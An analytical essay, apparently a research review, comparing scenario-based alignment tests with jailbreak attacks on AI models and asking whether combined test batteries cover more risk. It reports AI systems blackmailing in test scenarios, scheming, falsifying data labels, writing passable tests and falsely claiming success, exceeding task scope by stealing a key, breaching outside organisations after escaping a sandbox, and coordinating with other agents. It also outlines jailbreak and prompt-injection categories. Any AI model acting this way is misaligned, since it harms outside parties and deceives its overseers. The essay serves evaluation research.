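OpenAI tested whether a model puts its operator's instructions above a user's (the instruction hierarchy). To test jailbreaking, it disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways, and also had simulated students try to talk a model acting as a maths tutor into giving away answers. To test for hallucination, it asked models for facts about people and events without letting them search the web. To test for scheming, it worked with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, on 13 scenarios in which an agent faces conflicting goals, and ran each scenario 100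 times.

| Model | Anthropic's auditing agent | OpenAI's jailbreak tests | OpenAI's scheming scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Helped with clearly harmful requests | Much easier to jailbreak than o3 | Between o3 and o4-mini |
| GPT-4.1 | Helped with clearly harmful requests; encouraged delusions | Much easier to jailbreak than o3 | Between o3 and o4-mini |
| o3 | Refused harmless requests most often, in about 4% of transcripts | Few failures, mostly on encoded requests | Among the lowest rates |
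| o4-mini | Worse than o3 on many measures, including misuse | Few failures | Among the highest rates |
| Claude Opus 4 | Encouraged delusions; blew the whistle slightly more than the others | Some failures on requests put in the past tense | High with reasoning switched on |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Some flattery of users | Some failures on requests put in the past tense | Among the lowest rates |

The two companies' methods gave similar results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In Anthropic's scenarios, these models gave drug recipes and advice on planning attacks, usually because the simulated user simply asked and the operator's instructions encouraged the models to help. They were also the easiest models to jailbreak. Both results concern harmful compliance, so they fit the pattern in the comparisons across many models, where scores were correlated when two tests measured the same behaviour.

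The scheming scenarios rank the models differently from the jailbreak tests. They score acts such as breaking a promise to a supervisor, or planting bugs in an evaluation to protect the agent's own funding. OpenAI's o4-mini resisted jailbreaks about as well as o3 but had one of the highest rates of scheming, while the two models that were easiest to jailbreak fell in between. A developer choosing between o4-mini and GPT-4.1 would therefore favor o4-mini based on the jailbreak tests and GPT-4.1 based on the scheming scenarios.

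Scenario tests can rank the same models differently, so it would be premature to conclude that jailbreaks measure one thing and scenarios another. In Anthropic's blackmail scenarios, which were modified to work with reasoning models, o3 blackmailed in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. In OpenAI's scenarios, o3 was the safer of the two. Unprompted harmful action may cover several largely unrelated tendencies.

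Anthropic also gave a second agent an open-ended instruction to look for misaligned behaviour, with a focus on "behavior, character, and judgment", and ran it 50 times on each model. Despite this focus, in all six models it mainly found jailbreaks that used pretexts such as fiction or education to obtain harmful information, perhaps because these failures are the easiest to find and recognise in a short conversation. o3 had looked better than the Claude models in many of Anthropic's other tests, but not in this one.

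Models with similar scores can also fail on different inputs, so the scores alone don't show an attacker which approach to use on which model. In the maths tutor test, o3 and Sonnet 4 without reasoning performed best. Sonnet resisted appeals to authority and sympathy, such as a mention of a programme director or a blind learner, but was more likely to believe claims that the rules of tutoring had just changed. The reverse was true of o3.

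The remaining tests give some evidence against a general tendency towards caution. When the Claude models were unsure of a fact, they often declined to answer, with refusal rates as high as 70%, whereas o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up. But the Claude models were more easily fooled than o3 by harmful questions phrased in the past tense. In the instruction hierarchy tests, both Claude models and o3 protected a hidden password perfectly, and the Claude models did best when a user's wishes conflicted with the operator's.

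None of these comparisons is precise. Both companies relaxed some of the external filters that would have interfered with the tests, so the results don't describe ChatGPT or Claude as the public uses them. Bowman and colleagues warn against precise comparison and call the absolute scores meaningless because they depend on a "fairly arbitrary" set of seeds. They also ran OpenAI's models through software built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of transcripts. OpenAI's researchers read many of the apparent jailbreaks by hand and concluded that most of the gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's own reasoning models on the 60 questions came from the automatic grader, which often marked tactful refusals as compliance.

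The way each company developed its tests also introduced a bias. Anthropic built its blackmail scenarios around known faults in Claude, and OpenAI developed almost all of its scheming scenarios against its own small reasoning models. As with the case studies of summer 2026, each company's scenarios therefore probably make the other's models look better than they are. Averaging the two sets of results wouldn't reliably cancel this bias.

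### Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra

By September 2026, both companies were publishing far more about each new model, mostly in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release. Results from scenario-based alignment tests and jailbreak attacks still appear in separate parts of these reports.

Claude Opus 5.5 shows why a reader needs to look at both kinds of test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the best scores of any model to date on the company's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. But the section on agents in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models evaluated, in a test without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production.

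This may be due to a change in which requests the model considers acceptable rather than a loss of good values. Opus 5.5 also helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than the other models, so it may have become more willing to help with security work of every kind. The requests were also not jailbreaks. Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of its cyber safeguards, and that it temporarily widened its safety margin because the model is so capable. Strong filters around a model can make up for weak refusals, which a test of the model alone would not show.

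Even within harmful compliance, changes from the previous model varied by topic. In multi-turn conversations, Opus 5.5 did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations.

GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, improved on both kinds of test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists its resistance to jailbreaks and its better alignment separately. The table compares it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The first row comes from a separate OpenAI post and the rest from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Higher figures are safer in the first row, and lower figures are safer in the others.

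| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Refused requests in cyber jailbreak tests | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to get round a reviewer that had blocked a command | 5% | 0% |
| Worked round a warning or access error | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted service outside its task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions left on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

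The parallel gains may not reflect one underlying improvement, because OpenAI describes separate work on each. It trained Astra against automated attackers to make it robust, and penalised cheating and unauthorised actions during other tasks. We would expect parallel gains from a developer that works hard on everything, which was also the most awkward explanation for the general factor found across models.

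OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests may overstate Astra's gain over earlier GPT models, because the prompts came from attacker models instructed to break those earlier models. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 30% of all prompts, and their failures are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the prompts that beat the old model, the old model will fail on every one and the new model on 30%, although they are equally vulnerable. OpenAI acknowledges that older models should be expected to score low on these tests. It took half the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used in training, which helps address the concern that Astra might have learned one attacker's habits, but doesn't remove this selection effect. OpenAI also reports an improvement on a better test, in which the attacker reads Astra's replies and adapts.

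The last row of the table comes from replaying 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol 73, a difference too large to be explained by chance. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used the key to read messages. Nobody had asked it to do that, and no jailbreak was involved. Despite its lower total, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

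### Disagreement from outside testers

According to OpenAI's system card, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulations of hard cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside open-source projects in 60 of 499 runs (12%). It wrote malicious code for one project and made up identities to deceive the developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside projects in only 2 of 500 runs. Astra therefore mostly obeyed a clear limit but often treated the lack of one as permission, even though its reasoning touched on the scope of the task in all of the subset of runs that the institute examined.

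In OpenAI's planted-service test, by contrast, Astra made no attacks. Both tests measure whether an agent will leave its assigned task when a cyber challenge proves too hard. The forbidden target was part of the test's own infrastructure in OpenAI's test and a project on what appeared to be the internet in the institute's. OpenAI's summary gives no result for Sol in the institute's test, so it doesn't show whether Astra was an improvement there. The claim that a model is "better aligned" therefore applies to particular scenarios, just as a claim of robustness applies to particular attacks.

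Evaluation awareness makes both results harder to interpret. In the institute's test, Astra often considered that its environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. It may have attacked only because it thought nothing was real. But in real incidents, models from other companies wrongly concluded that parts of their environment were simulated before they went out of scope, so a model that attacks only targets it believes are fake may still attack real ones.

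The same doubt applies to low rates of misbehaviour. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra. It found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one level of reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

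OpenAI tried to control for test awareness in its replay of coding work by excluding tasks in which either model had mentioned being tested. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes test awareness a less likely explanation for the improvement in ordinary coding, although a model could recognize a test without saying so in its written reasoning.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

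Scenario results can apparently lead a developer to withhold a model. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved a public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

A jailbreak search would probably have missed this problem, since the agents had presumably been given tasks they were meant to do. The decision also fits the rules OpenAI had introduced for GPT-6 Astra, which had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely.

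The press accounts are weak evidence about the tests, however, because they don't establish how often the model overstepped or how it performed under jailbreak attack. OpenAI also made the decision about two months after its agents broke into another company's systems, and might have released a model with the same results a year earlier.

### Misled models and agents that exceed their task

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude for much of an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. The group had misled Claude about who it was working for and why. This was harmful compliance, because people asked the model to do the harmful work.

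Eight months later, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* briefly describes the breach. The agents had been given cyber problems, so their use of hacking was prompted, but nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face.

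The attackers in the espionage campaign told a plausible lie in ordinary language and needed Claude to keep helping over a long series of actions. This had little in common with jailbreaks that use optimised strings or randomly altered letters. An auditor playing a dishonest user, or a set of harmful tasks for an agent with tools, would come closer to reproducing the campaign. Jailbreak benchmarks that judge one answer at a time would test whether Claude refuses a request, but not whether it keeps helping over many actions.

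A published test had found this failure to see through a false purpose less than three months before Anthropic reported the campaign. In the exchange of August 2025, Anthropic's open-ended auditor got the company's own Claude Opus 4 to write a tool for a cyberattack by claiming that it was for authorised testing. The test did not indicate that anyone could use this weakness to run an operation on this scale.

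Earlier test results resemble the Hugging Face breach less closely. One of OpenAI's scheming scenarios from 2025 gave agents an impossible programming task, and o3 recognised that it was impossible, planned to write tests it could pass, and claimed to have finished. In both cases, an agent faced a problem it couldn't solve and found a way round it. But a reader of the 2025 result would have expected false reports of success, with little reason to expect a break-in at another company.

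OpenAI built its planted-service test after the breach, using some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, the set of cyber challenges the agents had been working on. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted services in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, which suggests that a scenario test could have exposed this tendency before the breach if someone had thought of the scenario. Jailbreak results did not point to this tendency, and FAR.AI's search, described earlier, found no universal jailbreak for Sol. The contrast is weaker because OpenAI ran the planted-service test without its cyber safeguards, and Sol refused only 59% of requests in OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests.

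OpenAI also observed agents contacting each other in the incident. This would have been hard to find even with the right scenario, because most tests run a single agent. On tasks like those in the incident, 43% of a sample of Sol's runs included some speculation about other agents and how to contact them, compared with under 4% for Astra. OpenAI has begun testing how agents respond to each other's messages, but acknowledges that its measurements don't cover agents working together for the same user, which it had noticed in internal testing.

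### Incidents without a count

OpenAI's disclosure of the breach prompted Anthropic to go back through transcripts of its own cybersecurity evaluations. It found three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Similar cases may exist at developers that haven't looked, or in places where nobody keeps transcripts.

The known incidents are therefore a poor sample. Agents exceeded their task during cyber evaluations, where developers give a capable model hacking tools and record everything it does. Companies find misuse mostly by monitoring accounts, and misusers try to avoid detection. If agents overstep just as often in ordinary office work, where the damage is smaller and fewer people check, those cases would probably never become public.

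Incidents can still change a developer's risk assessment. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low". It attributed the change to uncertainty created by the recent disclosures, not to the models' own test results. The incidents are also consistent with two possibilities that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations: evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and some misalignment that appears only in particular contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

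But these incidents can't show which kind of failure is more common, because nobody has published how many opportunities there were for each. Three breaches would be a rate of one in a thousand if there were 3,000 evaluation runs, but one in a million if there were 3 million. For the espionage campaign, we would need to know how many other groups had tried to mislead Claude and failed. Outsiders can't calculate these rates, since companies decide which tests to run and how much to publish. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi found that OpenAI's card for that model gave too little information compared with Anthropic's.

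The 34 serious flags are an exception because the total number of replayed tasks, 54,218, is known. They cover only coding by OpenAI's staff, with simulated tools. The comparison would also require a count of how often users got harmful help from the same model over a similar amount of work. Jailbreak success rates can't provide that count because they depend on the tester's budget.

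## Whether a combined battery covers more risks

A battery is a set of different tests that a developer runs on one model and reports together. Saying that a battery of scenario-based tests and jailbreak attacks covers more risks could mean that it tests for more kinds of risk, that it finds more failures, or that it finds more failures than the same amount of work on one kind of test.

Designers can easily include more kinds of risk in a combined battery. The battery will also find at least as many failures as either test alone if each test still runs in full. It is much harder to show that the battery finds more failures for the same amount of work, because that requires comparing it with each test on a matched budget.

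Suppose scenario testing finds 40 failures in a model in the first 50 hours, 18 more in the next 50, and 8 more in the 50 after that. Suppose also that 50 hours of jailbreak attacks find 12 failures, all of which the scenarios missed.

| Invented example: total hours | Failures found by scenarios alone | Failures found when the last 50 hours go to attacks |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 40 | – |
| 100 | 58 | 52 |
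| 150 | 66 | 70 |

After 100 hours, the battery has tested for two kinds of risk instead of one and found more failures than the 40 from the first 50 hours. But the developer would have found more by continuing with scenarios alone. At 150 hours, the battery has found more failures than scenarios alone would have, because additional scenarios reveal fewer new ones. The value of adding a second kind of test therefore depends on how much of the first kind the developer has already done.

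These counts give every failure equal weight. If the 12 include instructions for a weapon and the 18 are mostly small lies, the developer might reasonably prefer the battery at 100 hours too, because the failures it finds are more severe.

### Touching a risk and finding failures

Software testers have long measured coverage, the share of a program that their tests run. *Silent Success* (2026) cites a study by Inozemtseva and Holmes of 31,000 test suites for five Java systems and reports that the correlation between coverage and faults found was only low to moderate once the researchers controlled for suite size. Much of the apparent benefit of coverage came from having more tests.

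AI safety benchmarks also cluster around familiar risks. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They classified 170 as testing known risks with predetermined triggers, and 33 as searching for new examples of risks that researchers already understand, as fuzzing does. Only two looked for behaviour that nobody had anticipated. A developer could combine dozens of benchmarks from the largest group without getting much closer to finding an unexpected failure. Only 72 of the 210 include a statement of the risks they leave out. The reviewers counted by hand and warn that their figures are indicative.

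A category may also look better covered than it is. Li and colleagues found nine benchmarks that mainly test the safety of several agents working together, but all nine use isolated environments and give the agents limited tools.

### Comparisons with equal budgets

The closest thing to a matched comparison is a small security study, *Large Empirical Case Study*, in which Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026) searched for prompt injections against an agent running GPT-4o-mini. They counted an attack only if a planted instruction led directly to a dangerous operation that succeeded. One elaborate search program found five attacks in 180 seconds, all of one type. Three simpler programs, each with different settings and 60 seconds to run, found two attacks of different types.

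The researchers interpret this as a trade-off between the number of attacks and their variety. But one of the three programs found both attacks and the other two found none, so the variety didn't come from combining the programs. Chance is also a plausible explanation, because the comparison used one random seed, and in another experiment the number of alarms ranged from 0 to 16 when only the seed changed.

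Bhatt and colleagues ran up to 100 copies of a program with different seeds. They found four types of attack in about the first 20 copies and no new types after that, although the number of attacks kept rising, to 54. Whether the last 80 copies were worthwhile therefore depends on whether one counts attacks or types.

A comparison can still be informative when the budgets are unequal. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes two searches for ways past jailbreak defences, one with a median of 720 candidate prompts per behaviour and one with 24. If the smaller search does worse, its budget may be the reason, but a smaller budget can't explain a better result. Likewise, if a few hours of scenarios exposed failures that weeks of fuzzing had missed, that would be good evidence for the scenarios.

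### Categories and their combinations

A battery can include every category of attack and still miss most combinations of categories. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić et al., 2026) classifies prompt injections along nine dimensions with two categories each, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations. For example, the planted instruction may be visible to the user or hidden, and it may take effect always or only under some condition. Two test cases with opposite labels on every dimension would cover all 18 categories but only two of the 512 combinations.

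A more lenient standard requires only that every pair of categories from different dimensions appear together in at least one test. There are 36 pairs of dimensions and four ways to combine each pair, for 144 combinations. Together, the nine benchmarks that Chang and colleagues examined missed 19 of these, or 13%. Among combinations of two rarer categories, such as hidden and conditional, they missed 15 of 36. Large sample counts did little to improve coverage; one benchmark has 208,095 attack samples but only four scenarios.

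These gaps matter because a defence may handle each category separately but fail when they occur together. For example, a defence that limits what an agent may do on the basis of untrusted documents might stop a planted instruction to email an invoice to an attacker. But if the instruction tells the agent to save a rule in its memory, the agent may treat that rule as trusted guidance in a later session. A tester who tries a one-off instruction from an untrusted document and a memory attack from a trusted one has covered all four categories without testing a memory attack from an untrusted document.

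To test whether missing combinations hide failures, the researchers took 40 cases from AgentDojo and rewrote each one so that the attack was conditional, related to the user's topic, and aimed at changing content instead of adding actions. None of the originals worked on an agent running GPT-5.6-Luna, but seven of the new versions did. The difference is probably not due to chance. However, the researchers chose this model partly because it had resisted all the originals. They also had no control set of cases rewritten without the three properties, so the new wording may account for some of the effect.

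A battery that runs scenarios and jailbreaks only separately has a similar gap, and could miss interactions like the one described earlier for Llama-2-7B.

### How MLCommons chooses and scores attacks

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) makes an unusually explicit attempt to state what a jailbreak test covers. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops shared benchmarks, sorts single-turn jailbreaks by how they work into eight categories and 17 narrower mechanisms. The benchmark uses 12 published attacks, which together include at least one mechanism from each category. One attack was unsuitable for the automatic judge, and it was the only one in its category, so the results cover 11 attacks in seven categories.

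The benchmark has 24 harmful requests for each of 11 hazards. The researchers tried about 12,000 prompts on 12 models and kept those that at least two models answered unsafely. Among these, they favoured prompts that most models handled safely, and two people then chose clear, short ones that would be easy to turn into jailbreaks. The requests therefore show the effect of an attack well, but they are not typical harmful requests.

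The judge gives each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for treating the harmful act as acceptable and one for practical help with it. For most hazards, a 2 on either makes the answer unsafe. The researchers calculate a "resilience gap", the share of safe answers to plain requests minus the share under attack. Across eight open-weight models, the unsafe rate rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The rate changed much more for some hazards than for others.

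| Hazard | Unsafe, plain request | Unsafe, under attack | Gap in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

Testing only plain requests would have made the models look about 13 times safer on violent crimes than on sexual content, but under attack the rates of unsafe answers were nearly equal. The violent-crime rate on plain requests is imprecise because it is based on only three unsafe answers out of 192, but that imprecision is far too small to explain the rise under attack.

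Attacks that gave the model a role or a template to follow had the highest average unsafe rate, at 35.7%. Encodings, direct orders to ignore the rules, and small changes to the text had average rates of 12.0% to 14.9%. The small changes resemble fuzzing, but each request got far fewer attempts than a fuzzer would make.

The gap varied widely between models. It averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models, which implies an average of roughly zero for the five larger ones. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. They may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused, failed to understand the altered requests, or given answers that the judge misread. The results don't show which explanation is correct.

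The judge's errors are also hard to correct for. Compared with human labels, it missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If it had flagged safe answers at that rate in the benchmark itself, the measured unsafe rate would have been at least 37.9%, but it was half that. The judge must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe answers there, but we don't know how much smaller, so nobody can use these error rates to correct the results.

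MLCommons states that the benchmark excludes conversations of several turns and agents with tools, so it doesn't cover situations like the blackmail scenario.

### Tests that miss the same faults

How much a second test adds depends on whether it misses the same faults as the first. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask a similar question about AI safety techniques. If ten protections each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together in one of every ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the risk is still 10%, the same as with only one protection.

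Dung and Mai assessed seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a model learning early in training to fake good behaviour. They concluded that three techniques for training a model on feedback share almost all of these weaknesses. Their analysis is theoretical, and they describe it as exploratory.

The same arithmetic applies to tests. If two tests each miss 30% of some kind of fault, together they miss 9% if their misses are independent and 30% if they miss the same faults. But Dung and Mai leave safety evaluations out of their analysis, and a protection can stop harm directly, while a test helps only if someone acts on the result.

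A more serious difference is that their protections are redundant, meaning each one should be enough to prevent the same catastrophe, whereas scenarios and jailbreak attacks often target different behaviours. Suppose a scenario test misses 30% of models that would blackmail someone, and a developer adds a jailbreak benchmark unrelated to blackmail. The combined battery still misses 30% of those models. The two tests would find completely different failures, but this isn't the diversity that makes layered protections strong, because each risk would still have only one test.

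### False alarms and shared judges

Each additional test also adds false alarms. Suppose a model has 50 faults among 1,000 behaviours. One test finds 40 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the 950 sound behaviours, or about 48. A second test with the same false-alarm rate finds four more faults but flags about 45 more sound behaviours, so fewer than one in ten of its new findings are real. In practice, between 70% and 90% of the alarms in Bhatt and colleagues' searches were false.

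A supporter of batteries could reply that false alarms waste time but do no other harm if someone checks them. A second judge, independent of the first and with the same 5% error rate, would wrongly confirm only about two of the 45. Unfortunately, judge models tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 on a task unrelated to safety, which makes nine judges worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would all be wrong on fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5, and that using models from different families did not remove the shared errors.

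When scenario tests and jailbreak attacks share a judge, the failures it misses are worse for a combined battery than its false alarms. If the judge rates a veiled threat as harmless, it will pass the threat in both kinds of test, and adding more tests with the same judge won't help. People therefore need to read a random sample of the answers that passed as well as those that failed.

### A profile or a total

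Averaging a battery's scores into one number can hide a serious failure. One model might fail 5% of the items on each of ten tests, while another fails none on nine tests and 50% on the tenth, which contains requests for help with biological weapons. Both average 5%. Yu and colleagues make this criticism of HarmBench, which pools very different harms into one attack success rate.

An average also depends on which tests are in the battery. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) gives the example of a suite of 12 benchmarks in which pointing at objects counts twice as much as spatial reasoning about video, because two benchmarks measure pointing. Similarly, if a developer adds a second jailbreak benchmark to a battery of one jailbreak benchmark and one scenario test, the weight of jailbreaks in the average rises from half to two thirds.

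Weights could correct this, but people would have to agree on them. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 15.2% of those for sexual content. Sexual requests were also more than a hundred times as common as self-harm requests in a collection of real conversations, so the weighted difference is about 800-fold. (The published weighted figure for sexual content is lower, apparently because the calculation swapped the prevalence figures for sexual content and violence.) With weights like these, failing to refuse a rare request for a weapon would barely count unless the weights also reflected severity. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks grade severity, and only 14 of those justify their scale.

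A profile, which reports each score separately, avoids these choices and can reveal changes that a total hides. In *MobileJailBench* (2026), the phone agents' refusal rate fell from 26.8% to 6.6% when the harmful purpose of a task was less explicit. The attack success rate also fell slightly, from 59.8% to 56.4%, so the agents would have seemed a little safer by that measure alone.

The main argument for a total score is that the separate scores are noisy. A model with no failures on 24 requests could still have a failure rate of about 14%. If a developer set a limit for each of 11 hazards, and an acceptable model had a 5% chance of breaching each one by bad luck, the model would breach at least one 43% of the time. MLCommons withholds each model's results by hazard partly because it can't yet give reliable margins of error. It publishes an overall grade and gap for each model, but a buyer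 can't tell from these which model is most likely to help with a weapon.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the profile, set firm limits for only the few most severe harms, and test for those harms with many more items. Weighing a clean jailbreak result against a worrying scenario result would still take judgment. Kaur calculates how much a clean result can prove, but has not formally worked out how to combine different kinds of evidence.

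### A crossed experiment

Researchers could measure what a combined battery adds by testing the same behaviours with scenarios, with attacks, and with both. To test whether an agent leaks a confidential file, for example, they could compare four conditions. In the plain condition, the agent does routine office work. The scenario condition gives it a motive to leak the file, the attack condition adds an optimised string to the plain condition, and the combined condition adds the string to the scenario. Running each condition with and without a user asking for the leak would separate the effect of the test method from the effect of the request.

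Other studies have already used parts of this design. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) varies three pressures independently across 16 settings while keeping the agent's task and permissions the same. *Jailbreak Context Lingers* (2026) crosses 192 agent tasks with two jailbreak contexts and other variations, giving 1,536 matched pairs of runs per agent. When the researchers found that a version of a task didn't support its intended label, they removed it from every condition to keep the comparison fair.

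To match the budgets, the researchers could allow 400 attempts per behaviour for scenarios alone, 400 for attacks alone, and 400 for a combined battery made up of the first 200 attempts of each. They could also count the work of writing scenarios and finding attack strings towards each budget. The battery's gain is the number of behaviours it exposes minus the number that the better single test exposes in 400 attempts.

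The combined condition would show whether scenarios and attacks interact. *SameFact* (2026), a study of how agents respond to safety information, uses a calculation that here would be

interaction = (both − attack only) − (scenario only − plain).

If the failure rates were 45% with both the attack and the scenario, 20% with the attack only, 10% with the scenario only and 1% with neither, adding the scenario would raise the rate by 25 percentage points when the attack was present and by 9 when it was absent. The interaction would be the difference, 16 percentage points. To estimate the uncertainty, researchers should resample whole behaviours, since repeated attempts at one behaviour are not independent.

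Uncertain labels can leave such a result in doubt. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) estimates an interaction of 35 points between a role-play story and an added suffix, but depending on how the uncertain labels are resolved, the interaction could be anywhere from −10 to +64. At least two judge models should therefore label the answers with the condition hidden, and people should label a random sample from each condition.

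The experiment would also need a long list of behaviours. Suppose it tested 200, and the battery exposed 20 that 400 scenario attempts missed, while the scenario attempts exposed 10 that the battery missed. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten. With 400 behaviours and the same proportions, it would occur about one time in 70.
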